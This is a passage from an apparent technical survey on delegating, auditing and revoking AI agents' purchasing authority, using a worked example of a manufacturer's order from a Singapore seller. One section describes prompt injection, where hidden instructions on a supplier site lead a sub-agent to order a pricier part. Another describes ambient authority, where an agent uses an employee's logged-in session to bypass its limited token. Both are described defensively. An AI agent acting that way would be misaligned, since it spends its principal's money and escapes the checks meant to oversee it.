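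It is also unclear who should keep the total. GLEIF considers a similar question, who should run the software that approves or blocks a payment, and lists five candidates: the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity network, a specialised start-up and the buyer itself. A bank sees every payment from the account, so it is a natural choice for card purchases. In the example, however, the seller ships first and invoices later, so at 10:04 the bank has no payment to count. The manufacturer would have to keep the total itself or pay its operator to do so.

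### Permissions written in different words

Software can compare numbers and dates, but it cannot tell by itself whether the scope "order-parts" in the manufacturer's system allows more or less than "purchase.create" in the seller's. Hardt and colleagues note that OAuth does not define any scope values, and Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service that uses it. This works as long as the same engineers name the scopes and write the code that checks them.

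Even a simple limit can be unclear between parties that have not dealt with each other before. The 50,000 euros may or may not include shipping and import duties. An order priced in Singapore dollars needs an exchange rate, and a software licence for a machine may or may not count as a part. Until both sides agree on these points, an automatic attenuation check cannot determine whether one permission lies within another. In the meantime, a seller can either write a translation for every new customer or accept only permissions that are too simple to misread.

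### Signed payment mandates

Companies have gone furthest towards a common vocabulary in consumer payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in 2025, centres on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

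If the user is present, they approve the exact basket. Otherwise they approve limits in advance, and AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how. The agent drafts the limits, such as acceptable items, merchants and a maximum price. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by conventional software rather than a language model, then shows them to the user. Once the user consents, the limits become part of a signed "open" mandate that also contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs the basket and its price. The agent then creates a "closed" mandate for that basket and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check both signatures and compare the purchase with the limits. The closed payment mandate also contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's basket, so the agent cannot use it to pay for a different basket.

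AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which the open mandate lets an agent pay one named merchant up to 200 dollars within an hour, and the closed mandate is for 199 dollars.

How far a merchant can rely on the signature depends on who made it. In one version of AP2, the user signs with a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts. In the other, the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, and the merchant has to trust that every such provider really asked the user. In both, the agent drafts the text that the user approves, and a user who skims it may approve wider limits than they intended.

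AP2's vocabulary gives each kind of limit a fixed name and a rule for checking it. A verifier must reject any limit it does not recognise. This is safe, but a merchant with older software will turn away valid purchases. The units are also still confusing. The payment mandate's documentation defines the range for a single payment in cents, yet its example has a maximum of 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, and the example is 1000.00. One verifier might read a budget of 50000 as 50,000 euros and another as 500 euros.

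A budget in AP2 also needs the running total described above, because the verifier has to add each new amount to everything spent before. To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several baskets, AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present another basket until it has received a rejection for the previous one. It is odd to rely on the shopping agent for this safeguard, since the same specification treats it as a potential attacker. It would be better to rely on a payment company that kept a record of the mandates it had already seen. AP2 also does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it would not cover the three sub-agents.

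Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a version 0.1 draft, takes a similar approach. It uses layers of signed statements to show that an agent acted within the authority a person had delegated. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, notes that Mastercard developed it with Google. Mastercard designed it to work with other payment networks too. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would draw on both specifications for its own work on purchases by agents.

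### Agent Mandate Credentials for companies

In AP2 a shopper authorises the agent, whereas under GLEIF's proposed Agent Mandate Credential a company officer would do so. The proposal would extend the vLEI, the signed credential that ties a company to a key. An officer with a credential for their role would issue the agent a mandate stating what kinds of action it may take, up to what amount, with which counterparties and for how long.

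GLEIF gives the example of a finance director who gives an agent a mandate to exchange currencies up to a set limit. When the agent finds an opportunity, it sends its payment provider an instruction and the chain of credentials from the company through the finance director to the mandate. The provider checks the chain, confirms that nobody has withdrawn the mandate and compares the payment with the limit. The agent never has the login for the company's account.

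With this credential, the seller in Singapore could see which person at the manufacturer gave the permission, which an OAuth token does not show. Whether that person has the legal power to commit the company is a separate matter. The credential is still a proposal, and GLEIF has yet to define its fields and checking rules. Payment providers would need a standard way to receive it. GLEIF has not decided whether an agent may pass its mandate on to sub-agents or whether each sub-agent needs a separate one from the officer. Its planned trial of supplier payments excludes chains of several agents. If each sub-agent needed its own mandate, the finance director would at least know how many sub-agents there were and could divide the budget between them.

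### Human approval of one exact action

A principal may want an agent to work alone on small matters and ask about large ones. Suppose the manufacturer requires a manager to approve any order above 30,000 euros. The manager sees the order for 38,000 euros, and software computes a digital fingerprint of its details, including the parts, price, seller and delivery address. The manager signs the fingerprint. The seller then computes the fingerprint again from the order it receives. If the sub-agent has changed the price by even a cent, the two fingerprints do not match.

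Reece adds several conditions to this idea. The permission itself must include the rule that a manager has to approve, and agents along the chain may make that rule stricter but may not remove it. A seller whose software cannot process the rule must refuse the order. Each approval covers only one order. If the connection fails after the sub-agent has sent the order, the sub-agent must find out what happened to the first attempt and may not resend the order on the same approval.

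A refused order must leave the approval intact. Otherwise a malicious agent could submit orders that differ slightly from the approved one, and each refusal would use up an approval. The manager would have to keep approving the same purchase, while the records would show a system correctly rejecting bad orders.

Reece compares two existing systems with these conditions, based on what their developers said in July and August 2026. OASNT takes three fingerprints, one of the action, one of the exact content displayed to the approver and one that ties the token to a single request. When a tester redirected an approved token to a different action, the system refused it. EMILIA also ties an approval to one exact action and accepts it only once. But neither system includes the approval rule in the delegated permission. OASNT keeps it in the settings of the service that receives the request. In the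 purchase, the seller would therefore have to learn about the manufacturer's 30,000-euro rule some other way, and a seller unaware of it would accept the order without an approval.

The fingerprint proves which content the software prepared for approval, but not that a screen displayed it. No signature can prove that the manager read and understood the content.

Blackburn and colleagues apply the same technique to payments made by people. In one of their examples, a company approves an invoice, but the beneficiary's account number changes before the money leaves. Because their fingerprint includes the destination account, the approval would no longer match the payment.

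### Checking limits while the agent works

A token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, but circumstances can change while an agent works. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese technology company Huawei that rechecks an agent's permissions at each request. Many companies already grant access based on relationships, so an employee may read a document because she owns it or belongs to a certain team. The system adds agents and delegations to these relationships without rewriting the existing rules.

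An agent's request succeeds only if both the existing rules and the delegation allow it, which is similar to Reece's check of both sets of rights. A delegation can carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or applying only inside the company's network. It can also cover some resources and exclude others, so an employee could let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. If the agent passes on part of its task, the next agent's authority must be narrower.

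Ibrahim and Li support the design with mathematical proofs that agents cannot obtain access outside these rules. They also tested how much the additional checks slow down access decisions on large artificial sets of permissions. These results help a company judge whether the system would be fast enough to use, but they don't show how well employees would choose the limits.

The system also depends on one central service that stores all the relationships. A manufacturer could use it to control what its purchasing agent does with company files. The seller in Singapore would have to contact the manufacturer for every order to consult it, and few companies would open their internal permissions to a foreign supplier. The manufacturer could still use the service to decide whether the agent may send an order, but the seller would need a signed permission that it could check without contacting the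 manufacturer.

### Misuse within the limits

A valid permission does not guarantee a sensible action. Suppose a sub-agent is comparing suppliers' websites, and one site contains hidden instructions for AI agents to order a more expensive part because the usual one is supposedly discontinued. Hiding instructions in material that an agent reads is an attack called prompt injection. If the sub-agent obeys, it may send an order for 38,000 euros with a genuine signature, within its limit and before its token expires, and the order will pass every check that the seller can perform.

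Reece excludes such misuse from the requirements, arguing that limits determine what an agent may do, not how well it reasons. Ibrahim and Li doubt that instructions to the model can reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. They therefore favour tight permissions, which limit the damage a deceived agent can do. For the manufacturer, a working limit on the total would cap the loss at 50,000 euros, while three separate limits of 40,000 would allow a loss of up to 120,000.

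Finer limits reduce the damage further. If the manufacturer's permission had listed the acceptable parts, as an AP2 checkout mandate can, the order for the expensive substitute would have failed. But someone has to write the list, and an agent that may buy only what its principal has already chosen is less useful. The manufacturer may have wanted an agent because it did not know which parts were available. Requiring a manager to approve large orders would also help, if the manager noticed that the part was wrong.

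### Ambient authority

An agent can also bypass the permission delegated to it. Suppose the sub-agent holds a limited token but runs in a web browser where an employee of the manufacturer is logged in to the seller's site. The sub-agent can click "order" in the open session, and the seller will treat the order as the employee's. Access that an agent gets from its surroundings, rather than by delegation, is called ambient authority. It can come from saved passwords, open sessions or keys stored on the same computer.

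Reece acknowledges that the ten requirements cannot deal with this. They concern what a seller can conclude from the permission it receives, and in this case it receives none. The problem is especially serious for human approval, because an agent that can use the employee's own login may also be able to give the approval. No signature can then show that a person made the decision.

One remedy is to run agents in an environment without passwords or open sessions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes SUDP, a system in which a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a description of one operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation. The agent has no credentials it could use on its own, but the custodian becomes an attractive target for thieves.

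Services could also refuse agents that use a customer's ordinary login, but they would have to tell agents from people, which is hard when some agents look like human visitors. If a seller cannot rule out that an agent acted through another route, a successful check of the agent's permission does not show that the permission governed the action. Reece recommends that verification software in such cases report the permission as valid but mark whether it governed the action as "indeterminate".

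## Recording what agents did so that it can be proved later

Ordinary logs usually show that a payment or booking took place, but not what the user asked for or what each agent passed on. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) illustrates this gap with a traveller who asks an AI agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

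The companies involved also have reasons to blame one another. *Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world* (Précsényi, 2026) describes a chain in which one party only trained the model, another only built the tool and another only bought it.

### Finding the agent at fault

Suppose the traveller asked for an economy seat for at most 200 euros. An investigator can find the fault by comparing what each agent received with what it passed on. If the traveller's agent asked for economy and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the agency's agent made the change. If the airline's agent received a request for economy but issued a business-class ticket, the airline is at fault. If the traveller's own agent left out the price limit, the traveller's complaint is against that agent's provider.

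The comparison needs evidence from both sides of each handover, because the agency could claim that the request it received was already for business class. If the traveller's agent signs every request it sends, the agency cannot produce a signed request for business class unless the agent sent one.

Even complete records may not settle the matter if the instruction was vague. If the traveller wrote just "cheap", and the cheapest airline had only business class left, every agent may have followed its instructions.

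### Who writes which record

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each party records its own part of the work, so no central observer has to watch everything. The design is in an individual Internet-Draft of September 2026, and its field names are placeholders. The records are for later investigations and do not stop a bad order.

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|---|
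| Interaction | The user's side | Instructions, answers, approvals and refusals | The request for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | The agent that passes on work | Who gave which permission to whom, and its limits | The limits that the traveller's agent gave the agency's agent |
| Action | The agent that acts | What it did, for whom and with which permission | The agency's request to the airline |
| Change of authorisation | Whoever changes the permission | The old and new permission, the cause and the person responsible | The traveller's approval of a higher price |
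| Service | The service that receives the request | The request as it arrived, and the result | The airline's record of the booking |

The draft is not yet consistent about service records, which appear in its overview but not in its list of record types. It also defines action records as capturing events where they took effect, which is often at the service. A final standard would have to specify who writes which records, because the receiving service's record is a check on the agent's own account. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record the request they observed rather than the agent's description of it.

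The records are linked by information that every request carries: a trace identifier that stays the same for the whole job, a reference to the event that led to the request, and details of who is acting and for whom. This information can travel in the access token or in web request headers. An investigator collects all records with the same trace identifier, then follows the references back from the ticket to the traveller's instruction. Software engineers already trace faults across large systems in a similar way, but the existing conventions don't cover identity, delegation or permissions.

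The records of changed permissions have a further use. Read in order, they show which permission was in force at any moment.

The records then go to a store separate from the agent. Records that an agent keeps itself can help its operator find faults, but an outsider has little reason to believe them in a dispute. In the stricter version of the design, an independent auditing service converts the records into a common form and signs them with its own key. In the cheaper version, each operator runs its own store and sends copies to the other party's store over the connection the agents already use. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the operators. Still, the booking agency could not secretly change a record if the airline had a copy.

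Reece derives a similar requirement from delegation. No single organisation sees the whole chain of delegation, so each one's records need to reveal later alterations and fit together with the others'. Reece only recommends this, but most of the other requirements on the list are mandatory.

### What attestation and transparency logs prove

In the simplest form of attestation, whoever writes a record signs it. Remote attestation also provides evidence about the computer. Typically, a protected part of the computer measures the running software and signs the measurement. A separate verifier compares the measurement with those of approved software and issues a statement, which the operator attaches to the record. An investigator can then tell which program was running when the agent acted and how it was configured.

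A signed and attested record can still be false. Suppose the agency's approved software has a fault and writes "economy" in its records whenever it requests business class. The signature on the record is valid, and the attestation correctly identifies the software. Only the airline's record of the request reveals the error.

A transparency log is a register that parties can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. When an operator registers a signed record, the log returns a receipt. Such logs usually combine the digital fingerprints of all entries into a single value, so changing an old entry would change that value. The operator also cannot show one history to the airline and another to the traveller's lawyer. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several logs and comparing the logs if the stakes justify it, to avoid having to trust a single one.

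A transparency log's receipt proves that a company had made a statement by a certain time, not that the statement is true. The receipt is still useful because the company had to commit to its account before it knew what the other parties had recorded, and it cannot change that account once a dispute begins.

Missing records are harder to deal with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators that all collude. References between records can sometimes reveal a gap. If the airline's record refers to an earlier request that the agency cannot produce, the investigator at least knows whom to ask. But an agent that acts through ambient authority, such as an employee's logged-in session, leaves no delegation record. Where the parties have a contract, it could make whoever fails to produce a required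 record bear the loss. Companies would then have a reason to keep records that hurt them, which signatures alone do not provide.

### The records of the Singapore purchase

In the purchase of parts, the records could show that the manufacturer gave its permission on 2 June and that the purchasing agent passed on part of that permission shortly before the order.

| Time | Record | Written by | Content |
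|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Interaction | The manufacturer | A buyer tells the purchasing agent to order parts |
| 2 June | Change of authorisation | The manufacturer | The agent may now spend up to 50,000 euros until 30 June |
| 09:50 | Delegation | The first US company | The purchasing agent passes up to 40,000 euros to the sub-agent |
| 09:55 | Service | The seller | The seller fetches revocation information, which shows no withdrawal |
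| 10:00 | Change of authorisation | The manufacturer | The manufacturer withdraws the permission |
| 10:04 | Action | The second US company | The sub-agent orders parts for 38,000 euros |
| 10:04 | Service | The seller | The order arrives, its signatures are valid and the revocation information is nine minutes old |

Together these records show that the order came four minutes after the withdrawal and that the seller was within its 15-minute limit. No party could show this alone, because the manufacturer doesn't know what the seller checked and the seller doesn't know when the manufacturer withdrew the permission. If the purchasing agent gave each of the three sub-agents 40,000 euros, the delegation records would also show that it had handed out more than twice its budget.

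The records could still lack two important facts. The draft does not define the fields of a service record, so the seller might not record how old its revocation information was, and would then struggle to prove that it had kept to its own limit. The records also don't show whether the second US company knew of the withdrawal when its sub-agent sent the order. In the draft's example, the record of a changed permission shows who changed it and why, but not when anyone else found out. A standard for cross-border use should therefore require companies to record when they send and receive notice of a withdrawal.

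### The international standard on AI event logging

A more general standard, ISO/IEC 24970 on event logging in AI systems, is further along. ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international standards, have drafted it jointly. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO (2026) did not list it among the standards published in July.

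The earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers log entries made during normal operation (including errors and user requests), during automated monitoring (for example, when software detects that a model's performance has drifted) and when a person intervenes. A company chooses which events to log according to their risk and must justify the choice in its technical documentation. The documentation must also cover the accuracy of timestamps, the data retention policy and what the system does if the log's memory is full.

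VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists what log entries must contain. Most of the required information concerns errors, such as error codes, severity and attempts at recovery. Entries also include times, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user. Précsényi describes ISO/IEC 24970 as offering a universal logging schema, but according to VDE it does not impose a fixed one. Two companies could both comply and still need to translate their logs before combining them.

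Under the 2025 draft, other AI systems can be a source of log data, including when one system hands a decision to another, but no clause covers permissions that one organisation passes to another. The second US company could therefore comply by recording every fault in its sub-agent under the company's own internal names, without recording whose permission the sub-agent was using.

A European companion draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, refers to the ISO/IEC text and is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. Under the draft, a system is traceable if an authority or the system's provider can reconstruct how it worked and confirm that it stayed within its intended purpose. The seller in Singapore is neither an authority nor the provider, and wants to know instead whether the manufacturer had permitted the order.

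The ISO/IEC text's general rules on documentation, security and access could complement the delegation records and shared context in the IETF text. Someone would still have to write the rules for using them together.

### Clocks and delays

In the disputed purchase, the order arrived four minutes after the withdrawal. If the seller's clock is five minutes slow, its log shows the order arriving at 09:59, a minute before the withdrawal. References between records show that the order came after the delegation, because the order depends on it, but they cannot show whether it came after the withdrawal, because neither record refers to the other.

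ISO/IEC asks for timestamps whose accuracy is "appropriate" to the event and the system's purpose. That is reasonable within a single company but too vague between strangers, who may disagree about what is appropriate. A cross-border standard could set a maximum error, such as one second, and require every party to synchronise with a recognised time source. It should also require each timestamp to include its time zone. If the times in the example are German, the seller's local clock would show 16:04 when the order arrives.

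A transparency log can issue a receipt at 10:05 that independently proves a record existed by then, but the receipt doesn't prove that the event happened at 10:04. The seller could wait an hour before registering its record and change it in its own favour in the meantime. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network permits. A standard could set a maximum delay and treat records registered later as weaker evidence.

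### How long to keep records, and data protection

If the manufacturer keeps its records for ten years, the seller for five and the second US company for thirty days, nobody can reconstruct the whole chain after a month. Neither text prevents this, because ISO/IEC asks each company to document its own retention policy, and Kühlewind and Birkholz leave retention to later guidance.

The European draft has a more specific rule that if an AI system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Basing the period on the time an investigation needs is better than setting an arbitrary number of months. But CEN defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so a mistaken order for machine parts would normally fall outside the rule. For commercial purchases, the equivalent would be to keep the records until the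 deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

Keeping records that long can conflict with data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. People can also demand deletion in some circumstances, unless the data is needed for legal claims. The flight records might contain the traveller's name, travel dates and a remark about a medical condition. A company cannot justify keeping all of that for years just because someone might sue.

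According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, too, only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should be stored for long. One way to apply this is to keep different types of record for different periods. Conversations with an agent contain the most personal detail and could be deleted first. Delegation records could be kept longer, because they mostly contain identifiers, limits and dates, and matter most in a dispute over permission. If a dispute begins, the parties should stop deleting anything connected with it.

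Transparency logs appear to make the conflict worse, because nobody can delete an entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a digital fingerprint of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere. The company can then delete the text while the fingerprint stays in the log. If the text is short or predictable, someone could guess it, compute the fingerprint of the guess and see whether it matches. Adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the company keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the text.

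Deleting a record's text also weakens the evidence, because the remaining fingerprint proves that the record existed but not what it contained. A company might delete an embarrassing record and cite data protection. Giving both parties a copy of their shared records helps, because if one party deletes its copy, the fingerprint can still show that the other's is genuine.

### Who may read the records

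The seller in Singapore may need the second US company's action record to prove that the sub-agent sent the order. The seller probably has no contract with that company, which may not want to help. Under the ISO/IEC draft, as VDE describes it, each organisation's rules determine who can read, write or delete its logs. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. These precautions are sensible, but they don't give the seller a right to see the logs.

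A cross-border standard could define which records each party may obtain and when. In a dispute over an order, for instance, the seller could receive the delegation records and permission changes that apply to that order, but not the manufacturer's conversations with its agent. An independent auditor could see more and report only the conclusion. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a common way for auditors to search records by agent, principal or period, with access controls. This would make records easier to find, but auditors would still need someone to grant them access.

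### Objections on privacy and cost

Someone who never opens a record can still learn a good deal from the shared context. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that it shows outsiders that a larger job is under way, roughly how big it is and which parties have taken part. In the purchase, the seller might learn that the manufacturer uses two US companies and has split its order among several agents. Companies already use the same kind of tracing data to profile accounts, and attackers use it to study a target.

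To limit this, the manufacturer could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless identifier before sending the order, and keep the key itself. Agents could also use a different identifier with each service, or encrypt the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. These measures protect against casual observers, but the seller would then need the manufacturer's cooperation to reconstruct the chain, and the manufacturer may be its opponent in the dispute. An independent body could instead hold the key and release it under agreed conditions. Even so, a log that contains only fingerprints still reveals when something happened.

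The other main objection is the burden of record-keeping. ISO/IEC acknowledges that logging adds complexity and can slow down an AI system. Independent stores and remote attestation add expense that a small parts seller may find hard to justify. But the IETF draft makes attestation and transparency logs optional, depending on how strong the auditors need the evidence to be. A signed request and a signed confirmation may be enough for a 20-euro order, while a 38,000-euro order could justify registration in a log.

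ISO/IEC similarly lets each company decide what to record according to risk. This works less well when someone else bears the loss. If the second US company does not keep the record of the 10:04 order, it saves a little storage, but the manufacturer and the seller must argue over 38,000 euros. A short list of compulsory records for every cross-border order would take that choice away from the company with the least to lose. The list would cover the grant, each delegation, any withdrawal, the order and the seller's check.

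## Withdrawing an agent's authority and stopping its work

The manufacturer withdrew its permission at 10:00, yet the sub-agent's order passed the seller's checks at 10:04 because news of the withdrawal had not reached Singapore. Faster notice would have prevented this order, but it would not have stopped an order the seller was already packing or brought back parts already on a plane.

### Three meanings of revocation

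"Revocation" can mean ending the permission for new actions, halting work already under way, or undoing completed actions. If the manufacturer ends the permission, the seller refuses the next order. If it halts the work, an order waiting in a queue at the second US company never goes out. Undoing a completed purchase means sending the parts back and getting a refund.

A seller that knows an agent's authority has been withdrawn can refuse new orders by itself. Halting work is harder, because someone has to find every place where the work continues, including other companies' systems. Undoing effects takes new actions, such as booking a courier to return goods. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that these actions need their own authorisation, so an agent that has just lost its permission cannot arrange the return. Some effects, such as the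 disclosure of a trade secret, cannot be undone.

### How a seller learns of a withdrawal

Most established methods only end the permission for new actions. The simplest is to make tokens expire quickly. Suppose the manufacturer's authorisation server gives the sub-agent access tokens that last five minutes. After the withdrawal, the server stops issuing them, and the sub-agent's last one expires within five minutes. The server must also reject refresh tokens, which the agent could otherwise exchange for new access tokens. The seller only has to check the expiry time, but short lifetimes make every agent dependent on the server, and an outage of more than five minutes would stop them all.

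The seller can instead ask the issuer whether the token is still valid before accepting each order. A withdrawal then takes effect at the next order, but the seller has to call the issuer during the sale, which Reece wants to avoid.

*Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) describes two other methods, both long used for website certificates. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed list of the certificates an issuer has withdrawn. The relying party downloads the list, checks the signature and looks for the certificate. Issuers typically update these lists at fixed times, from daily to monthly, so a list may omit recent withdrawals. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the relying party asks a server about one certificate, and the server answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

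*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a newer format that applies the idea of a list to several common types of token. The issuer writes into each token the web address of a list and a position in that list. The list is signed and compressed, and has a short status code at each position. To withdraw a token, the issuer changes its code and publishes the list again. The seller downloads the whole list, checks the signature and reads the code at the token's position, so the issuer cannot tell which of the many tokens on the list the seller is checking. By November 2026 the IETF had approved the format and was preparing it for publication as a standard.

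The issuer can also send notice of a withdrawal itself. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved a standard for this, the Shared Signals Framework, in September 2025. The seller subscribes to a stream of notices from the manufacturer's server. When the manufacturer ends the permission, the server sends a signed message that identifies what it has withdrawn. The seller checks the signature, acknowledges the message and refuses further orders. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, receivers can also collect messages at intervals.

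*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), a companion specification, defines standard notices, such as one for a revoked session, and covers "human or robotic users". It assumes that sender and receiver already cooperate. A seller with thousands of business customers might need thousands of subscriptions, and it could not receive notices from a customer it had never dealt with. The seller also can't tell whether a notice was lost or never sent, so it still needs expiring tokens or a list to fall back on. In a dispute, however, the seller's acknowledgement of a notice would help prove when it learned of the withdrawal.

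Most of the adopters listed in FOSDEM's slides make identity and security software, but the list also includes Apple and Disney. A further profile, meant to make different products work together, was unfinished in September 2026, when the working group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

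| Method | What the seller does | Longest delay before it refuses new orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Reads the expiry time | The token's remaining life | An issuer's outage stops its agents |
| Asking the issuer | Sends a query for each order | Almost none | Every sale depends on the issuer, which sees each one |
| Signed list | Downloads a list at intervals | The publication interval plus the time the seller keeps its copy | The list may be out of date |
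| Pushed notice | Subscribes and listens | The delivery time, if the notice arrives | A lost notice goes unnoticed |

### What happened to certificate revocation on the web

Browsers have used several of these methods on a very large scale, and for many years revocation rarely worked. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers go ahead with a connection if the OCSP server doesn't respond. If they refused to connect, they would lose access to a great many websites whenever one issuer's server failed. But an attacker who has stolen a website's private key and controls the victim's connection can block the query, so the check fails when it matters most. Ristić concluded in *The Slow Death of OCSP* (January 2025) that OCSP was not making anyone more secure.

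OCSP was also slow, expensive and bad for privacy. It delayed new connections by a median of 100 milliseconds, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, and revealed to issuers which websites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, handled about 340 billion OCSP queries a month at the peak in 2025. It shut the service down that August, mainly for privacy reasons, and now publishes only revocation lists (Aas 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

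Complete lists of revocations were long too large for browsers to download regularly. The issuers that Mozilla trusts maintain about three thousand lists, totalling 300 megabytes. Chrome receives a hand-picked selection of about 1% of all revocations. Since 2025, the desktop version of Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of all revocations, which takes about 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox updates the record every 12 hours and checks it on the user's computer, so the check doesn't reveal to anyone else which websites the user visits.

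The industry is also shortening the life of certificates. Let's Encrypt currently issues 90-day certificates by default and offers six-day certificates as an option, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Industry rules will limit all such certificates to 47 days from March 2029. The rules don't require revocation for the shortest-lived certificates, according to a participant in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *6 day certificates!?*.

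Firefox's solution would be hard to copy for agents because it draws on public logs of certificates, and few companies would publish every permission they give an agent. Twelve hours is also a long time for an agent that can place an order every minute. Tokens that last minutes seem more suitable, with frequently updated status lists for longer permissions such as the manufacturer's mandate until 30 June. The sellers would also need a firm rule for what to do when data is missing, because browsers made their checks nearly worthless by proceeding without it.

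### How long a withdrawal can take

Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every *p* minutes and sellers keep each copy for *c* minutes. In the worst case, the manufacturer withdraws its permission just after a list comes out, so the withdrawal appears only in the next list, *p* minutes later. A seller that downloads the old list just before then will rely on it for another *c* minutes. It can therefore accept new orders for up to *p* + *c* minutes after the withdrawal, or until the token expires, if that is sooner.

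In the purchase, *c* is 15 minutes. The seller's data were nine minutes old at 10:04, so the seller accepted the order and would have accepted more until 10:10.

If the issuer publishes every ten minutes, the delay can reach 25 minutes. With hourly lists it could reach 75 minutes, but the sub-agent's token expires at 10:50, which limits the delay to 50 minutes. This assumes that the manufacturer's server doesn't issue a new token in the meantime.

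The formula also assumes that the seller counts the 15 minutes from the download. If the seller counts from when the issuer signed the list, the longest delay is 15 minutes, however often the issuer publishes. A list signed before 10:00 would be unusable after 10:15. The issuer would then have to publish at least every 15 minutes, or sellers would regularly have no usable list. A standard should specify which time to count from. Counting from the signature gives the principal a limit that does not depend on when each seller downloads its copy.

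Inside one organisation, the delay can be just a few seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested software that carries out agents' requests and checks a revocation service every five seconds. After a withdrawal, the software took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse all requests. The service presumably published each withdrawal immediately, so no publication interval added to the delay.

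A limit in minutes allows a fast agent to do more damage than a slow one. An agent that orders once a minute can place ten orders in the ten minutes after the withdrawal, while one that orders a hundred times a minute can place a thousand. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the number of operations between checks, however much time has passed. The seller could, for example, fetch new data after every five orders. A count alone would not have caught the order for 38,000 euros, so the seller might also want fresh data for any order above a certain value.

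### Refusing orders when the data are too old

Reece's requirement to avoid calls to the issuer conflicts with the requirement that withdrawals reach the seller promptly. Reece proposes a staleness bound, which limits how old the seller's information can be. Past that limit, the seller must be able to "fail safe", which normally means refusing the request. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*'s tests, the software lost contact with the revocation service in 1,000 cases, and in all of them it refused the request once its stored data had expired.

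A shorter bound on the age of a status list means more lost business when the server publishing it fails. Suppose the server that publishes the manufacturer's list fails for an hour, just after the seller has fetched a copy. With a bound of 15 minutes, the seller refuses the manufacturer's orders for 45 minutes. With a bound of two minutes, it refuses them for 58 minutes, and even a ten-minute failure would stop orders for eight. If many companies use the same server, all their agents stop together. An attacker could cause this by overloading the server.

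The bound can instead depend on the transaction's risk. In the payment design by Blackburn and colleagues, that risk determines whether the system can use a stored status or must request a current one. For example, the seller could accept a 20-euro order using a status that is 15 minutes old, but query the issuer about a 38,000-euro order. Only the few large orders would then depend on the issuer's server.

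Sellers of physical goods ship some time after they accept an order, so they can also check the status again before the goods leave the warehouse. Here, any check after 10:10 would have needed fresh data and could have revealed the withdrawal while the parts were still in Singapore. Whether the manufacturer already owes the price by then is a legal question. A download or an instant payment leaves no time for a second check, so the seller has to rely on the first.

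### Revocation along a delegation chain

A seller that checks only the sub-agent's token may miss a withdrawal further up the chain. All authority lower in the chain depends on the manufacturer's grant to the purchasing agent, so the seller needs the status of each link. If the links come from issuers that publish status updates at different intervals, how soon the seller learns of a withdrawal depends on which link was withdrawn.

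Token exchange complicates revocation because an authorisation server replaces one token with another at each step. Zhu and Wang note that cancelling the original token may leave the tokens derived from it in use. The server could record how its tokens derive from one another and cancel them together, but it cannot do so for tokens that another company's server issued. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* adds that much of the damage can occur while revocation notices are travelling down the chain, and that analyses which treat revocation as instantaneous overlook this damage.

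Heartbeats make it unnecessary to notify every sub-agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still active. If these heartbeats stop, its sub-agents' credentials lapse within a limited time. In the purchase, withdrawing the purchasing agent's permission would end its heartbeats and so stop all three sub-agents. A crash or network failure would do the same, so this method also trades reliability for faster withdrawal.

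### A sub-agent with two independent grants

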